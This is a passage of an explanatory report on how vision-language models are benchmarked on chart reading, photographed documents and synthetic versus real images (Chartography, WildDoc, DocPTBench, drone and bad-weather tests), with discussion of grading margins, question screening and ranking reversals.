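The grading rule may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues chose the 2% margin because they had found people's estimates consistently fell within it, but people met it on only 78.6% of the questions in CRBench and on about half of those about real combined charts. A percentage margin is stricter for small values. On an axis from 0 to 100, a reader can be off by 1.6 when the true value is 80 but only by 0.1 when it is 5. If the real charts have more small values, people and models will both score lower on them.

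ChartInstruct-7B, a model that specialises in charts, showed the opposite pattern, doing far better on real bar and line charts than on synthetic ones. Its developers had collected charts from the web, so the real ones may have resembled its training data more closely. For this model, that similarity seems to have mattered more than whether a chart was real.

CRBench's synthetic and real questions are only partly matched. A language model drafted the questions about real charts, while the answers for the synthetic ones come from the plotting code. The percentages also imply only 112 to 125 real questions per chart type, so a difference of two or three points, such as GPT-4o's on line charts, could be chance. Still, CRBench holds the chart type, the missing labels and the grading constant, which rules out many explanations for a gap in scores that a switch from ChartQA to ChartQAPro leaves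 open.

LegendBench uses fully generated charts to isolate another step, matching a line or bar to its name in the legend. The generator can reorder the legend's entries, which should leave every answer the same, or reassign the colours, which should change the answer. For example, if France is red and Spain is blue, and the legend swaps the two colours, France's highest value is now on the blue line. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that models were much better at keeping an answer when it should stay the same than at changing it when it should change. A model that ignored the legend would show this pattern, which an ordinary accuracy score might not reveal.

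### How Chartography works

Chartography consists of 100 tasks that professionals wrote about charts from their own fields. The charts include survival curves from medicine, candlestick charts of market prices, contour maps, and wind roses, which show how often and how strongly the wind blows from each direction. Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, found 81 of the charts online, most often on Wikimedia sites and in US agency publications. The task authors made the other 19.

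Each author had to supply the answer and a walkthrough listing every value they read and every calculation they made. Three other experts then checked the task. Questions may assume professional knowledge, such as a standard formula, but the chart must contain all the data. The model gets the question and the image in one message and cannot crop, zoom or run code.

When an answer requires estimation, the author sets an acceptable range for that chart. Fifty-one tasks have such a range, 25 require an exact number, and 24 ask for an item, a set or a ranking. For a child's height on a growth chart with fine gridlines, the range is 100 to 101 cm, whereas ChartQA's 5% margin around 101 cm would accept 96 to 106 cm. On a coarse wind-speed map, Surge AI accepts 140 to 150 mph for an answer of 150.

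An answer with several parts is scored as correct only if every part is right. One task shows a wind rose and asks for the three directions from which winds above 8.5 metres per second blew longest. The correct answer is south, south-southwest and west. One model named the first two but gave southwest instead of west, so it received no credit. Winds that strong hardly ever blew from the southwest.

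Gemini 3.5 Flash grades the answers. It receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer but not the chart, so it cannot substitute its own reading of the chart for the expert's. It also graded its own answers, which ranked third in July 2026.

Each model configuration attempted each of the 100 tasks 20 times, and its score is the share of those 2,000 attempts that were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 45.0%, plus or minus 1.1 points. That margin is too narrow to cover chance in the choice of tasks, because repeated attempts don't add new tasks. With that variation included, the standard error could be as large as √(0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 5 points.

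#### One task, step by step

In one engineering task, the model must use a design chart to find the minimum width of a riprap apron at its downstream end. The apron is a bed of loose stones that prevents erosion at a pipe's outlet. The pipe is 48 inches in diameter and carries 73 cubic feet of water per second, and the chart has a separate curve for each pipe diameter.

An engineer would first find the 48-inch curve and look for a flow of 73. The curve doesn't extend that low, so by convention the engineer would use the lowest value plotted, which gives an apron 26 feet long. The width is the pipe's diameter plus this length, so the answer is 4 + 26 = 30 feet. Surge AI accepts answers from 29 to 31.

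One model extended the curve beyond its plotted range and read a length of about 32 feet. It then used a made-up formula that adds three times the diameter, which gave 12 + 32 = 44 feet. Either mistake alone would still have produced a wrong answer, 36 feet from the misread length or 38 feet from the made-up formula.

The first error is partly one of knowledge rather than vision, since nothing in the chart indicates that the reader should stop at the end of the curve. In other tasks, the model took the right approach but misread the image. On the growth chart, one model followed the correct curve but read 101.5 cm, half a centimetre too high. On a Sankey diagram, which shows flows as bands of different widths, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. Scores on three-dimensional surface plots were among the lowest, and no model used the projected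 gridlines that help people find a point's coordinates.

More reasoning effort usually improved scores, but by uneven amounts. Surge AI tested twelve models at two levels of effort, and eleven did better at the higher one. The median gain across all twelve was 4.5 points; GPT-5.4 gained 15.5 points, while Grok 4.5 lost 0.6. When Garre and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they often found that a model had misread a value near the start, then built a long, correct calculation on it without rechecking the chart.

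### The same tasks with tools

Anthropic tested its models on the same Chartography tasks with and without tools. The tools were a program for cropping the image and a workspace where the model could run code on it. Claude Opus 5 scored 29.6% without tools and 83.0% with them. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 17.0% and 75.0%.

These gains show that the models already had most of the professional knowledge that the tasks require, because cropping an image does not supply knowledge such as the formula for a riprap apron. The models mainly lacked precision in reading the image. With code, a model can enlarge a faint line or calculate a value from a pixel's position between two gridlines.

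Tools also narrowed the spread between models from 13 points to about three. In Anthropic's tests for the release of Claude Fable 5.1, that model scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with them. Claude Fable 5 rose from 36.6% to 84.2%, and Claude Opus 5 from 29.6% to 83.0%. Since one model reached 86.2%, errors in the answer key cannot be holding scores much below that level.

Whether testing with or without tools is more realistic depends on the job. Garre and colleagues exclude tools to isolate chart reading, and they encourage developers who use tools to report both results. But an engineering firm that uses a model to check designs has little reason to stop it from zooming in. For that firm, the score with tools is the better guide, and even at that score the model gets roughly one task in seven wrong.

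A model that scores high on Chartography with tools does not necessarily do as well on other scientific images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models code and image-inspection tools for 161 tasks based on many kinds of scientific images. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%. It answered 103 tasks correctly on all three attempts, which is also 64%, so the scoring appears to be stricter than Chartography's, which averages over attempts. Making more tool calls did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol, but their scores were 60% and 59%.

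### From 45% to 73% in four months

Scores without tools have risen quickly too. By late November 2026, Surge AI's *Chartography* leaderboard listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at 73.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 72.5%.

The order of the top four models means little, because only 2.4 points separate them and the same model's score can vary by more than that. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.2% in Surge AI's test, 44.8% on Anthropic's page and 42.6% in Anthropic's earlier report. The top four would count as close together on a saturation index, but they are still at least 13 points below the ceiling.

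Some model families improved sharply between versions on Surge AI's leaderboard. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 27.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.3%. The improvement could come from better vision, training on similar charts, or contamination, since Surge AI published the tasks and their answers in July. The scores alone are not enough to separate these causes. Surge AI wrote in its launch post that frontier models score below 50% on professional charts, but that was out of date within months.

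Surge AI sells data for training and evaluating AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still have much to learn. Other developers can check its measurements by rerunning the public tasks, and Anthropic's results for its own models are within a few points of Surge AI's. The choice of tasks is harder for outsiders to check.

### Choosing questions that models fail

Surge AI tested each task on frontier models and kept it only if at least one made a meaningful mistake. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but scores are lower than they would be on a random selection of the same professionals' questions.

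Suppose three models each answer 800 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, their mistakes are independent, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question. All three are right on about 512 questions (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the developers discard these. Each model is right on 288 of the remaining 488, so its score falls from 80% to 59%. The remaining questions all come from the original pool, so the material is no more realistic than before.

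A fourth model that is no better than the other three, but whose mistakes are independent of theirs, would score 80% on the new benchmark and appear to be a 21-point improvement. In practice, models tend to fail the same questions, so screening lowers scores even more. If all three had missed the same 200 questions, they would all score zero on a test made up of those questions.

Screening also raises the share of faulty questions. When the answer key is wrong, a good model's correct answer counts as a failure, so the question is kept. If 20 of the 1,000 candidates had wrong keys, nearly all 20 would remain after screening, and their share would rise from 2% to 4%. Benchmarks screened this way therefore need more careful review than others, and Chartography's three reviewers per task are a sensible precaution.

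For *WorldBench*, Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) listed 2,000 visual concepts, from crabs to shopping-cart pages, and found an image for each. They wrote a four-option question about each image, tried it on three or four frontier models, and revised it until at least one model got it wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the highest overall score, 64.0%, and scored 73.8% on documents, charts and tables.

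Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models used to screen the questions, but only for 542 of them. The researchers screened the rest with earlier models, because new ones kept coming out while they worked. The screening therefore affected some models more than others, and even the leading model's score is a poor estimate of how often it would fail on an ordinary question about such images.

Screening can lower scores without changing the order of models much. Yin and colleagues compared the accuracy of open models on WorldBench and three other general benchmarks, and found that WorldBench's average correlation with the others was 0.94. They stress that this was the lowest average of the four, and take it as evidence that visual variety tests something different. But 0.94 is still very high, partly because the models ranged from small to very large. WorldBench's clear contribution is that it leaves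 models more room to improve.

There is good evidence that Chartography's tasks were hard for models other than those used to select them. Several models that joined the leaderboard after July, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 25% and 41%. If screening alone had caused the low scores, models added later should have been much less affected. The errors in reading curves and thin flows are also real, regardless of how the tasks were chosen.

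Surge AI's removal of easy tasks matters more for its claim about professional work. Its launch post contrasts scores of about 90% on academic charts with scores below 50% on Chartography, and calls the difference "the boundary between impressive demos and dependable professional systems". But the older tests did not drop questions in the same way, and an engineer's day includes many charts that every model reads correctly. Chartography shows that models fail on some tasks that professionals do. To estimate how often models fail, Surge AI would have to score them on a random sample of all the candidate tasks, including the ones it discarded.

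## Photographed pages and degraded images

When an engineer photographs a chart in a printed manual, instead of uploading an image file as in Chartography, the photo adds tilt, shadow and blur. Any of these can make a model miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Written pages are well suited to measuring this effect because researchers can photograph a page for which they already have questions and answers.

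### What a camera does to a page

A digital page has straight lines of text, a consistent letter size within each font, and an evenly white background, but a phone photograph can change all three.

If the phone isn't parallel to the paper, the page becomes a trapezium and its lines slope. A line of text 17 cm wide that slopes by 3° is about 9 mm higher at one end than at the other, roughly the height of two lines of print. Software that cuts the page into horizontal strips will then mix words from different lines. Folds and curled pages are harder to correct because the slope changes from one spot to the next. The letters often stay legible, but it's hard to tell which row a number belongs to or which column comes next.

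Blur spreads ink into the gaps in and around characters, so a 3 can look like an 8 and a decimal point can vanish. Distance has a similar effect because it leaves fewer pixels for each character. When an A4 page fills an image 2,048 pixels high, a lowercase x in 10-point type is about 12 pixels tall, but when the page takes up only half the image's height, the x is about 6 pixels tall.

A shadow darkens ink and paper together, so software can often even out the brightness. Glare can turn both white, and then no processing can recover the text. Photographing a screen can produce moiré, wavy coloured bands that appear when the screen's pixel grid doesn't line up with the camera sensor's grid.

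A photograph may also include things that are not part of the original page. *MATHREAL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the flaws in photographs of school mathematics questions into 14 kinds. Four involve image quality (blur, exposure, shadow and glare), four involve geometry (rotation, tilt, an oblique angle and bent paper), and six involve extra content, such as handwritten answers, marks on a figure, or print showing through from the back.

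### The same questions on photographed pages

WildDoc (2025) consists of photographs of documents from DocVQA, ChartQA and the table benchmark TableVQA-Bench, with four photographs per question. *DocIntent* gives results for 17 models, including these six. The average and consistency scores both give equal weight to the three parts. Consistency requires a correct answer on all four photographs.

| Model | Documents (ANLS) | Charts (accuracy) | Tables (accuracy) | Average | Consistency |
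|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8 | 66.7 | 89.5 | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| Doubao-2.0-Pro | 82.7 | 62.3 | 84.6 | 76.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.5 | 51.9 | 71.1 | 68.5 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.4 | 50.0 | 59.1 | 57.5 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 63.2 | 31.9 | 59.6 | 51.6 | 31.9 |

Two of these models also have scores on the ordinary DocVQA test, which uses clean pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.6 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 95.3, a gap of 0.3 points. On WildDoc's photographs, Gemini scored 2.8 points lower and Qwen 12.8 points lower, which widened the gap to 10.3 points. The comparison is not perfectly matched, since the clean scores cover DocVQA's whole test set and WildDoc may not use all of its pages. But a difference in questions alone is unlikely to explain why Qwen lost more than four times as much as Gemini.

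Gemini's 66.7% on WildDoc's charts isn't directly comparable with the 90% or so that frontier models reach on ChartQA, because the accuracy reported for WildDoc requires an exact match, without ChartQA's 5% margin. A model that reads 46 off both the clean and photographed versions of a bar whose true value is 47 is marked correct only on the clean one.

*DocIntent* treats the gap between average score and consistency as a sign of poor robustness. Some gap is inevitable, since a model can't get more questions right on all four photographs than it gets right on average, but the size of the gap is still informative. On tables, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 64.2% but a consistency of 33.6%. The 30.6-point gap must come from questions that it answered correctly on one, two or three of the photographs. Each of these questions adds at most three quarters of its weight to the accuracy, so GPT-5.2 must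 have answered at least about 41% of the table questions correctly on some photographs and incorrectly on others.

Gemini's results on charts were quite different, with 66.7% accuracy and 59.6% consistency. Only 7.1 points of its accuracy came from questions it got right on some photographs but not others. Even if it got each of those right on just one photograph, they would make up only 28% of the chart questions, so it failed at least 12% of the questions on every photograph. A particular shadow or angle can't explain those failures. Hard questions or strict grading are more likely causes.

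### Losing the layout

Answering a question about a page may require only one legible number, but parsing the page, or converting all of it into structured text, also requires the right order of paragraphs and the right cells in every table. In *DocPTBench*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested parsing on 981 digital documents and on photographed versions of them. They also ran the photographs through a commercial service that flattens curved or tilted pages.

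The scores below are edit distances for English pages, averaged over text, formulas, tables and reading order. Edit distance is the share of the output that would have to change to match the reference, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Type | Digital | Photographed | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | Specialised parser | 10.5 | 37.5 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Specialised parser | 13.4 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
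| olmOCR2 | Specialised parser | 16.1 | 27.8 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 14.8 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | General model | 16.6 | 27.7 | 19.0 |
| Kimi-VL | General model | 36.5 | 69.6 | 41.1 |

Five of the six specialised parsers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on digital pages, but none did on photographed pages. Someone choosing a parser for a phone app from the digital scores would therefore have chosen badly. Flattening the photographed pages put PaddleOCR-VL ahead of Gemini again.

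Du and colleagues report that edit distance rose by an average of 18 points for general models and 25 for specialised ones. Their explanation is that many specialised parsers first find text regions and assume that each fits an upright rectangle. On a warped page, such a rectangle cuts off part of one paragraph and includes part of the next. The large recovery after flattening supports this explanation, but model type alone is a poor predictor of the loss. The specialised olmOCR2 lost about as much as the general Qwen-VL-Max, and the general Kimi-VL lost more than the specialised PaddleOCR-VL.

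For five of the six models in the table, flattening removed 78–88% of the added error. Gemini, the sixth, had lost only 3.4 points, and flattening restored 1.3 of them. Du and colleagues attribute the remaining error to blur and uneven lighting, which flattening doesn't correct. The flattening service also appears to crop and enhance images, so the change in geometry may not account for the whole recovery.

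#### Translating a photographed page

Du and colleagues also asked models to translate the documents, and gave them the plain text of each one as a baseline. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale up to 100. These are the scores for English-to-Chinese translation when the prompt told models to transcribe the page first.

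| Model | Plain text | Digital page | Photographed page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 69.4 | 47.6 | 37.4 |
| Kimi-VL | 68.0 | 42.4 | 12.1 |
| Doubao-1.6-vision | 54.9 | 41.6 | 39.6 |

Du and colleagues call poor image quality the fundamental bottleneck. Kimi-VL's results fit that claim, since it lost 30 points between the digital page and the photographed one. But Qwen-VL-Max lost 22 points going from plain text to a clean digital page, and only another 10 when the page was photographed. Extracting text from a page layout was therefore the larger problem for that model.

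They also argue that better parsing leads to better translation, but the results for Doubao-1.6-vision don't fit this claim well. Its edit distance on English pages rose from 22.5 to 54.7 on the photographed versions, one of the worst results in the study, yet its translations lost only 2 points. If it had misread half of the characters, its translations would probably have been much worse. Some of its parsing error may therefore come from how it arranged its output rather than from misreading.

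Another Qwen model drafted the reference translations and people then corrected them, which may favour Qwen-VL-Max in comparisons between models. Any such bias should matter less when comparing one model's scores on digital and photographed pages.

### Photographed homework

WildDoc and DocPTBench start with existing documents, whereas Feng and colleagues used photographs that people had taken for their own purposes. They selected 2,000 school mathematics questions from 1.5 million images uploaded by users. The questions are in Chinese, and each needs a figure. The model receives only the photograph, so it has to read the question before solving it. The selection probably left out the worst photographs, because three models each had to classify an image as containing one complete question with an essential figure before it could be selected.

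At release, Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro scored highest of 40 multimodal models, with 53.9% on a subset of 480 questions. This score includes partial credit, so a question with three of its four parts correct counts as 0.75. Its score was 41.0% when every part had to be correct.

Poor photographs account for only part of the missing credit. When Feng and colleagues added the correct text of the question and a written description of the figure, the leader's score rose to 64.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 66.0%. Even then, both models earned only about two thirds of the credit, so much of the difficulty lies in the mathematics. Grok-4's score rose from 5.4% to 57.7%, which suggests that it could do much of the mathematics but could barely read the photographs.

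For 1,255 of the questions, the dataset also includes a clean version that annotators found on the web. Feng and colleagues tested 24 models on both versions of 175 questions. Accuracy was on average 6.2 points higher on the clean images, and 21 models improved. OpenAI's o3 gained 12.4 points, from 40.7% to 53.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.3% on both. Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro fell 3 points, from 62.9% to 59.9%, and lost first place to Doubao-seed-1.6.

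A 3-point drop on 175 questions could be chance, but a photograph might also plausibly help. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned from many phone photographs in training. They also note that pupils' handwritten answers and marks on figures sometimes point to the solution. A clean image without the pupil's working therefore contains less information as well as less noise, so the comparison is not strictly matched. The clean images may also have an advantage, since models could have seen questions from the web during training.

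Some kinds of interference affect one model much more than another. Feng and colleagues linked rotated images to a loss of about 25 points in strict accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning and about 20 for Doubao-seed-1.6, but found little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They believe Gemini's training data included many rotated images.

### Artificial damage and real photographs

Bending, blurring or darkening a clean image with software takes far less work than photographing a page. Of the 1,381 "photographed" images in DocPTBench, 981 were simulated this way and only 400 are real photographs, which show 100 of the documents under four conditions each. The main results combine the two groups, so the drops in the parsing table mostly measure how models handle simulated photographs. It isn't possible to tell from the combined scores whether real photographs are harder.

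Experiments in *ChartArena* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) give some indirect evidence about how well generated images prepare models for real photographs. The benchmark has 2,400 charts in English and Chinese, divided equally among digital charts, photographs of charts on paper or screens, and photographs of hand-drawn charts. The model has to turn each chart back into data. For a chart of numbers, the scoring program breaks the output into small facts, such as "Class 1, Physics, 79", and measures how much they overlap with the reference, allowing for small errors. For a flowchart, it compares boxes and arrows.

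The three groups mostly contain different charts, so a lower score on photographs could partly reflect harder content. Content can affect scores a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 59.2 on the English charts and 73.2 on the Chinese ones, although both sets have the same mix of digital, photographed and hand-drawn images. The Chinese numerical charts contain about 20% fewer facts to extract.

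It is safer to compare how much each group improves when the same model receives different training. Peng and colleagues trained HunyuanOCR, a small document-reading model, in stages. These are its scores on charts of numbers.

| Training | Digital | Photographed | Hand-drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 56.3 | 49.7 | 37.4 |
| 4 million generated charts | 62.5 | 50.2 | 38.1 |
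| The same, then 60,000 more generated charts | 63.9 | 51.2 | 39.9 |
| The same 4 million, then 20,000 charts that include real photographs | 62.8 | 56.3 | 44.7 |
| The same 4 million, then both smaller sets | 63.1 | 57.8 | 44.9 |

The 4 million generated charts raised the score on digital charts by 6.2 points but the score on photographed charts by only 0.5, which almost doubled the gap. The smaller set with real photographs then raised scores on photographed and hand-drawn charts far more than a generated set three times its size did.

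The experiment tested only one kind of artificial damage, geometric warping, so it does not show that artificial damage is useless. The researchers applied the warping, along with font changes, to the smaller set of generated charts, and did not try to imitate glare, shadow or moiré. The warping and font changes helped a little, since removing them from the combined training set lowered the score by 0.3 points on photographed charts and 0.7 on hand-drawn ones. The training photographs also had an advantage because the same team collected them in the same styles as the test images, so part of the gain may not carry over to photographs taken by other people.

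Simple measurements of an image can't replace such tests. The hand-drawn English charts have the highest average resolution of any group in the benchmark, at 1.95 megapixels, but the lowest measured sharpness.

### Cleaning the image first

If damage to the image causes the loss, repairing the image before the model answers should reduce that loss. *DocIntent* tests this on WildDoc with tools that remove blur, warping, shadow, uneven lighting and moiré, and rotate the page.

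The model first judges whether it can answer the question from the photograph as it is. If it can't, it identifies the most obstructive defect, runs the matching tool, and compares the images before and after. If the relevant text has become harder to read, the system goes back to the earlier image and stops using that tool. The cycle repeats until the model can answer, has no useful tools left, or reaches the limit of ten rounds.

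The researchers compared this with simpler methods, including one in which 40 graduate students with experience in restoring documents chose the tools. The table shows average scores on WildDoc.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| All five repair tools, in a fixed order | 63.5 | 79.5 |
| Tools that the model chose in advance | 68.5 | 83.1 |
| Tools that experts chose without seeing the question | 71.8 | 84.0 |
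| Tools that experts chose after seeing the question | 72.2 | 84.5 |
| DocIntent | 71.6 | 84.3 |

Cleaning every image made results worse, because the tools can distort or smear legible text. Choosing tools in advance avoided most of that harm but brought no real benefit. The option to undo a bad repair was especially important for the weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 69.2 without it.

*DocIntent* has no scores for clean charts or tables, so the share of the loss that cleaning recovers can be estimated only for documents. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 95.3 on clean pages to 82.5 on photographs, and cleaning raised its score to 85.4, recovering 23% of the loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much less, falling from 95.6 to 92.8, and cleaning raised its score to 94.1, recovering 46%. These shares are rough because the clean and photographed sets may contain different questions.

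Choosing tools better would not have helped much more. On documents, the experts who saw the questions recovered about 30% of Qwen's loss and 43% of Gemini's using the same tools. The main limits are therefore the tools themselves and damage, such as glare, that no tool can undo.

Flattening removed far more of the added error in DocPTBench, typically around 80%. But parsing scores depend on layout, which flattening restores directly, and a program generated most of the benchmark's distortions. A different flattening service may also account for part of the difference.

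Cleaning helped some other models more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 8.9 points on average and GPT-5.2 gained 6.6, although GPT-5.2 used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes) per question. On clean DocVQA pages, the procedure lowered the scores of both models tested, by 0.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model's judgement of legibility may be useful even without repair tools. On WildDoc's documents, GPT-5.2 scored 87.3 on the images it judged good enough to answer from and 41.9 on the rest. An app could use that judgement to decide when to ask the user for another photograph, which might recover text lost under glare.

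## When synthetic tests predict real performance and when they do not

A synthetic test can agree with a real one on models' scores, on their ranking, or on which model is best. A developer choosing a model to read photographed receipts needs only the last kind of agreement, so they could use a synthetic test even if all its scores were wrong, as long as the right model came first.

A synthetic test can rank models correctly without predicting their real scores, and it can get most of the ranking right without identifying the best model. Suppose three models score 90%, 85% and 60% on synthetic receipts and 70%, 64% and 50% on real ones. The scores differ by up to 21 points, but the order is the same, much as it was on the rebuilt ImageNet tests. Now suppose ten models finish in the same order on both tests, except that the top two swap places. The rank correlation is 0.99, but the model with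 the highest synthetic score is not the best on real data. A buyer choosing one of four models only needs the test to identify the best one, but deciding whether a model is accurate enough to work unsupervised requires synthetic scores that match the real ones.

### Choosing a model from drone images

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, examined whether synthetic drone images can be used to choose between models. They calculated the margin between each pair of models (one model's score minus the other's) on real images and again on synthetic ones.

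To see how much of a margin could be due to chance, they used the bootstrap. They drew 76 images at random from a set of 76, allowing repeats, so some images appeared more than once and others not at all. They recalculated the margin on the new set, repeated this 10,000 times, and kept the range that held the middle 95% of the results. They scored every model on the same drawn images, which makes this a paired comparison.

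If the real and synthetic ranges lie on the same side of zero, the pair is *preserved*. If they lie on opposite sides, it is *reversed*. If either range includes zero, the pair is *unresolved* because there are too few data to tell whether it is preserved or reversed.

#### Road debris: the leader stays first

Zhi and colleagues applied this method to four systems that find debris on roads. To make the synthetic images, they took frames from real drone videos of city streets and used the image generator Nano Banana Pro to add debris. A multimodal model and then a person rejected unconvincing images, and annotators drew boxes around the debris in the rest. The final sets had 76 real and 200 synthetic images, with about 5.5 pieces of debris per image in both.

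A system's box is a hit if it matches an annotator's box closely enough. The score, called F1, is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of the false alarms, the misses and twice the hits. A perfect system scores 1.

| System | F1, real | F1, synthetic | False alarms per image, real | False alarms per image, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
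| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

All four systems scored lower on the synthetic images than on the real ones but ranked in the same order. Of the six pairs of systems, three kept their order, none reversed, and three were unresolved. The three preserved pairs all include Gemini, which came first in all 10,000 draws on both kinds of image. The order of the other three systems is much less certain. When the researchers repeatedly cut the synthetic set to 76 images, Gemini always stayed first, but the full ranking matched the ranking on real images in only 71% of cases.

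The lack of reversals is weaker evidence than it seems, because a pair counts as reversed only if both ranges exclude zero. With few real images, a reversal is as hard to detect as an agreement.

The systems also failed differently on the synthetic images. Rex-Omni found about as much debris per synthetic image as per real one, 2.37 pieces compared with 2.25, but raised more than five times as many false alarms. With the false alarm rate it had on real images, it would have scored 0.48 on the synthetic ones, slightly more than its real score. A city that relied on the synthetic results would pick the right system but greatly overestimate how many false reports its staff would have to check.

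#### Traffic: the leader falls to last

The same researchers tested four detectors, programs that find objects from a fixed list, in this case eight classes including cars, vans and pedestrians. The 1,610 real images came from VisDrone, a public collection of drone images. The 446 synthetic images came from a company's collection showing fires, illegal fishing, illegal parking, water rescues and street vending.

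The measure was average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100. A detector scores higher when it finds more objects with fewer false alarms, and the score is averaged over ten thresholds for how closely its boxes must match the labeled ones.

| Detector | Real | Synthetic | Rank, real → synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | 1 → 4 |
| RF-DETR Medium | 19.13 | 39.12 | 2 → 1 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | 3 → 2 |
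| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | 4 → 3 |

This time every score rose on the synthetic images, but unevenly. RF-DETR gained 20 points and took the lead, while Faster R-CNN gained only 6 and fell from first to last. This reversed three of the six pairwise preferences, all involving Faster R-CNN, and the other three detectors kept their order.

Zhi and colleagues did not run the bootstrap on this test, so none of these changes counts as a reversal in their strict sense. Only 2.2 points separated the four detectors on the real images, so Faster R-CNN's first place there could be luck. Its last place on the synthetic images is less likely to be chance, since it finished almost 13 points behind RF-DETR. At the very least, the synthetic images suggested a clear winner among four detectors that scored close together on the real images.

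The two sets differed in more than the source of their images. All four detectors had been trained on VisDrone, so the real images resembled their training data but scenes of illegal fishing did not. The researchers also compared the synthetic scenes with 194 real images of the same five situations. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real images of illegal parking and in none of the synthetic ones. For fishing, parking and water rescue, about 1% or fewer of the synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of objects in the real images of the same situation.

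The absence of small objects would help explain why the scores rose, but Zhi and colleagues do not claim that it caused the change in order. The success with road debris does not show that starting from real frames is the solution, because the two tests used different tasks, models and generators.

### Artificial and real bad weather

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared many more models, using questions about videos with poor visibility. For the synthetic set, software added twelve kinds of damage to clear videos. It added rain, snow, fog or darkness to driving videos, and problems such as blur or a smeared lens to videos of daily life. This set has 32,523 multiple-choice questions about 10,841 damaged videos. The real set has 1,716 questions about 572 driving videos, nearly all recorded in rain, snow or fog or at night.

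Each video has three questions, from basic to demanding. In one rainy scene, the basic question is whether the car with the camera stopped for a red light, and the hardest is how many vehicles were initially waiting on the left.

The synthetic set uses the same questions for clear and damaged videos, so that comparison is matched. All 23 open models tested on both versions lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points of accuracy on the damaged videos. The comparison with real bad weather is unmatched, and some models changed rank order. The table shows the first model's lead over the second in each pair, in percentage points, on synthetic and then on real driving videos. A minus sign means the first model was behind.

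| Pair, synthetic → real | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 and Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 3.5 → −6.3 | 3.7 → −4.3 | 2.2 → −5.0 | 0.5 → −12.0 |
| Gemma 4-31B and Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 5.6 → −7.4 | 3.4 → −5.2 | 6.9 → −7.0 | 7.0 → −5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B and Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 4.7 → −7.5 | 3.2 → −6.4 | 3.5 → −6.8 | 6.0 → −5.0 |

The ranking reverses in all four conditions. The five-point difference on the 300 fog questions could be chance by itself, but the other three conditions differ in the same direction. On the whole real set, Cosmos-Reason2-32B scored 79.9% and Gemma 73.6%. That gap is more than four standard errors if the questions are treated as independent, which slightly overstates its significance because the questions come in groups of three.

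#### How much of the reversal is due to the weather

He and colleagues point out that the two sets contain different scenes and questions, and attribute the reversals to this broader difference. Their results for clear videos support that explanation. Across the whole synthetic set, MiniCPM scored 69.4% on the damaged videos and 79.1% on the clear versions, while Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored 67.1% and 76.9%. MiniCPM led by about two points with or without the damage, so the artificial rain and fog can't have created its lead. The damage did affect the gap between the larger models, with Gemma's lead over Cosmos-Reason2-32B growing from 1.1 points on clear videos to 3.0 on damaged ones. These totals include the videos of daily life, so they are only a rough guide to driving.

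Software wrote and checked nearly all the synthetic questions, and people reviewed those for only 23 of the 10,841 videos. For the real set, people wrote the questions or revised drafts by an AI model. The synthetic driving videos come from a collection of accidents, while the real ones come mostly from general driving footage. This difference in footage may be why all 23 models scored higher on the real driving videos. If real weather were the main difficulty, one would expect them to score lower.

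#### A high correlation with reversals in it

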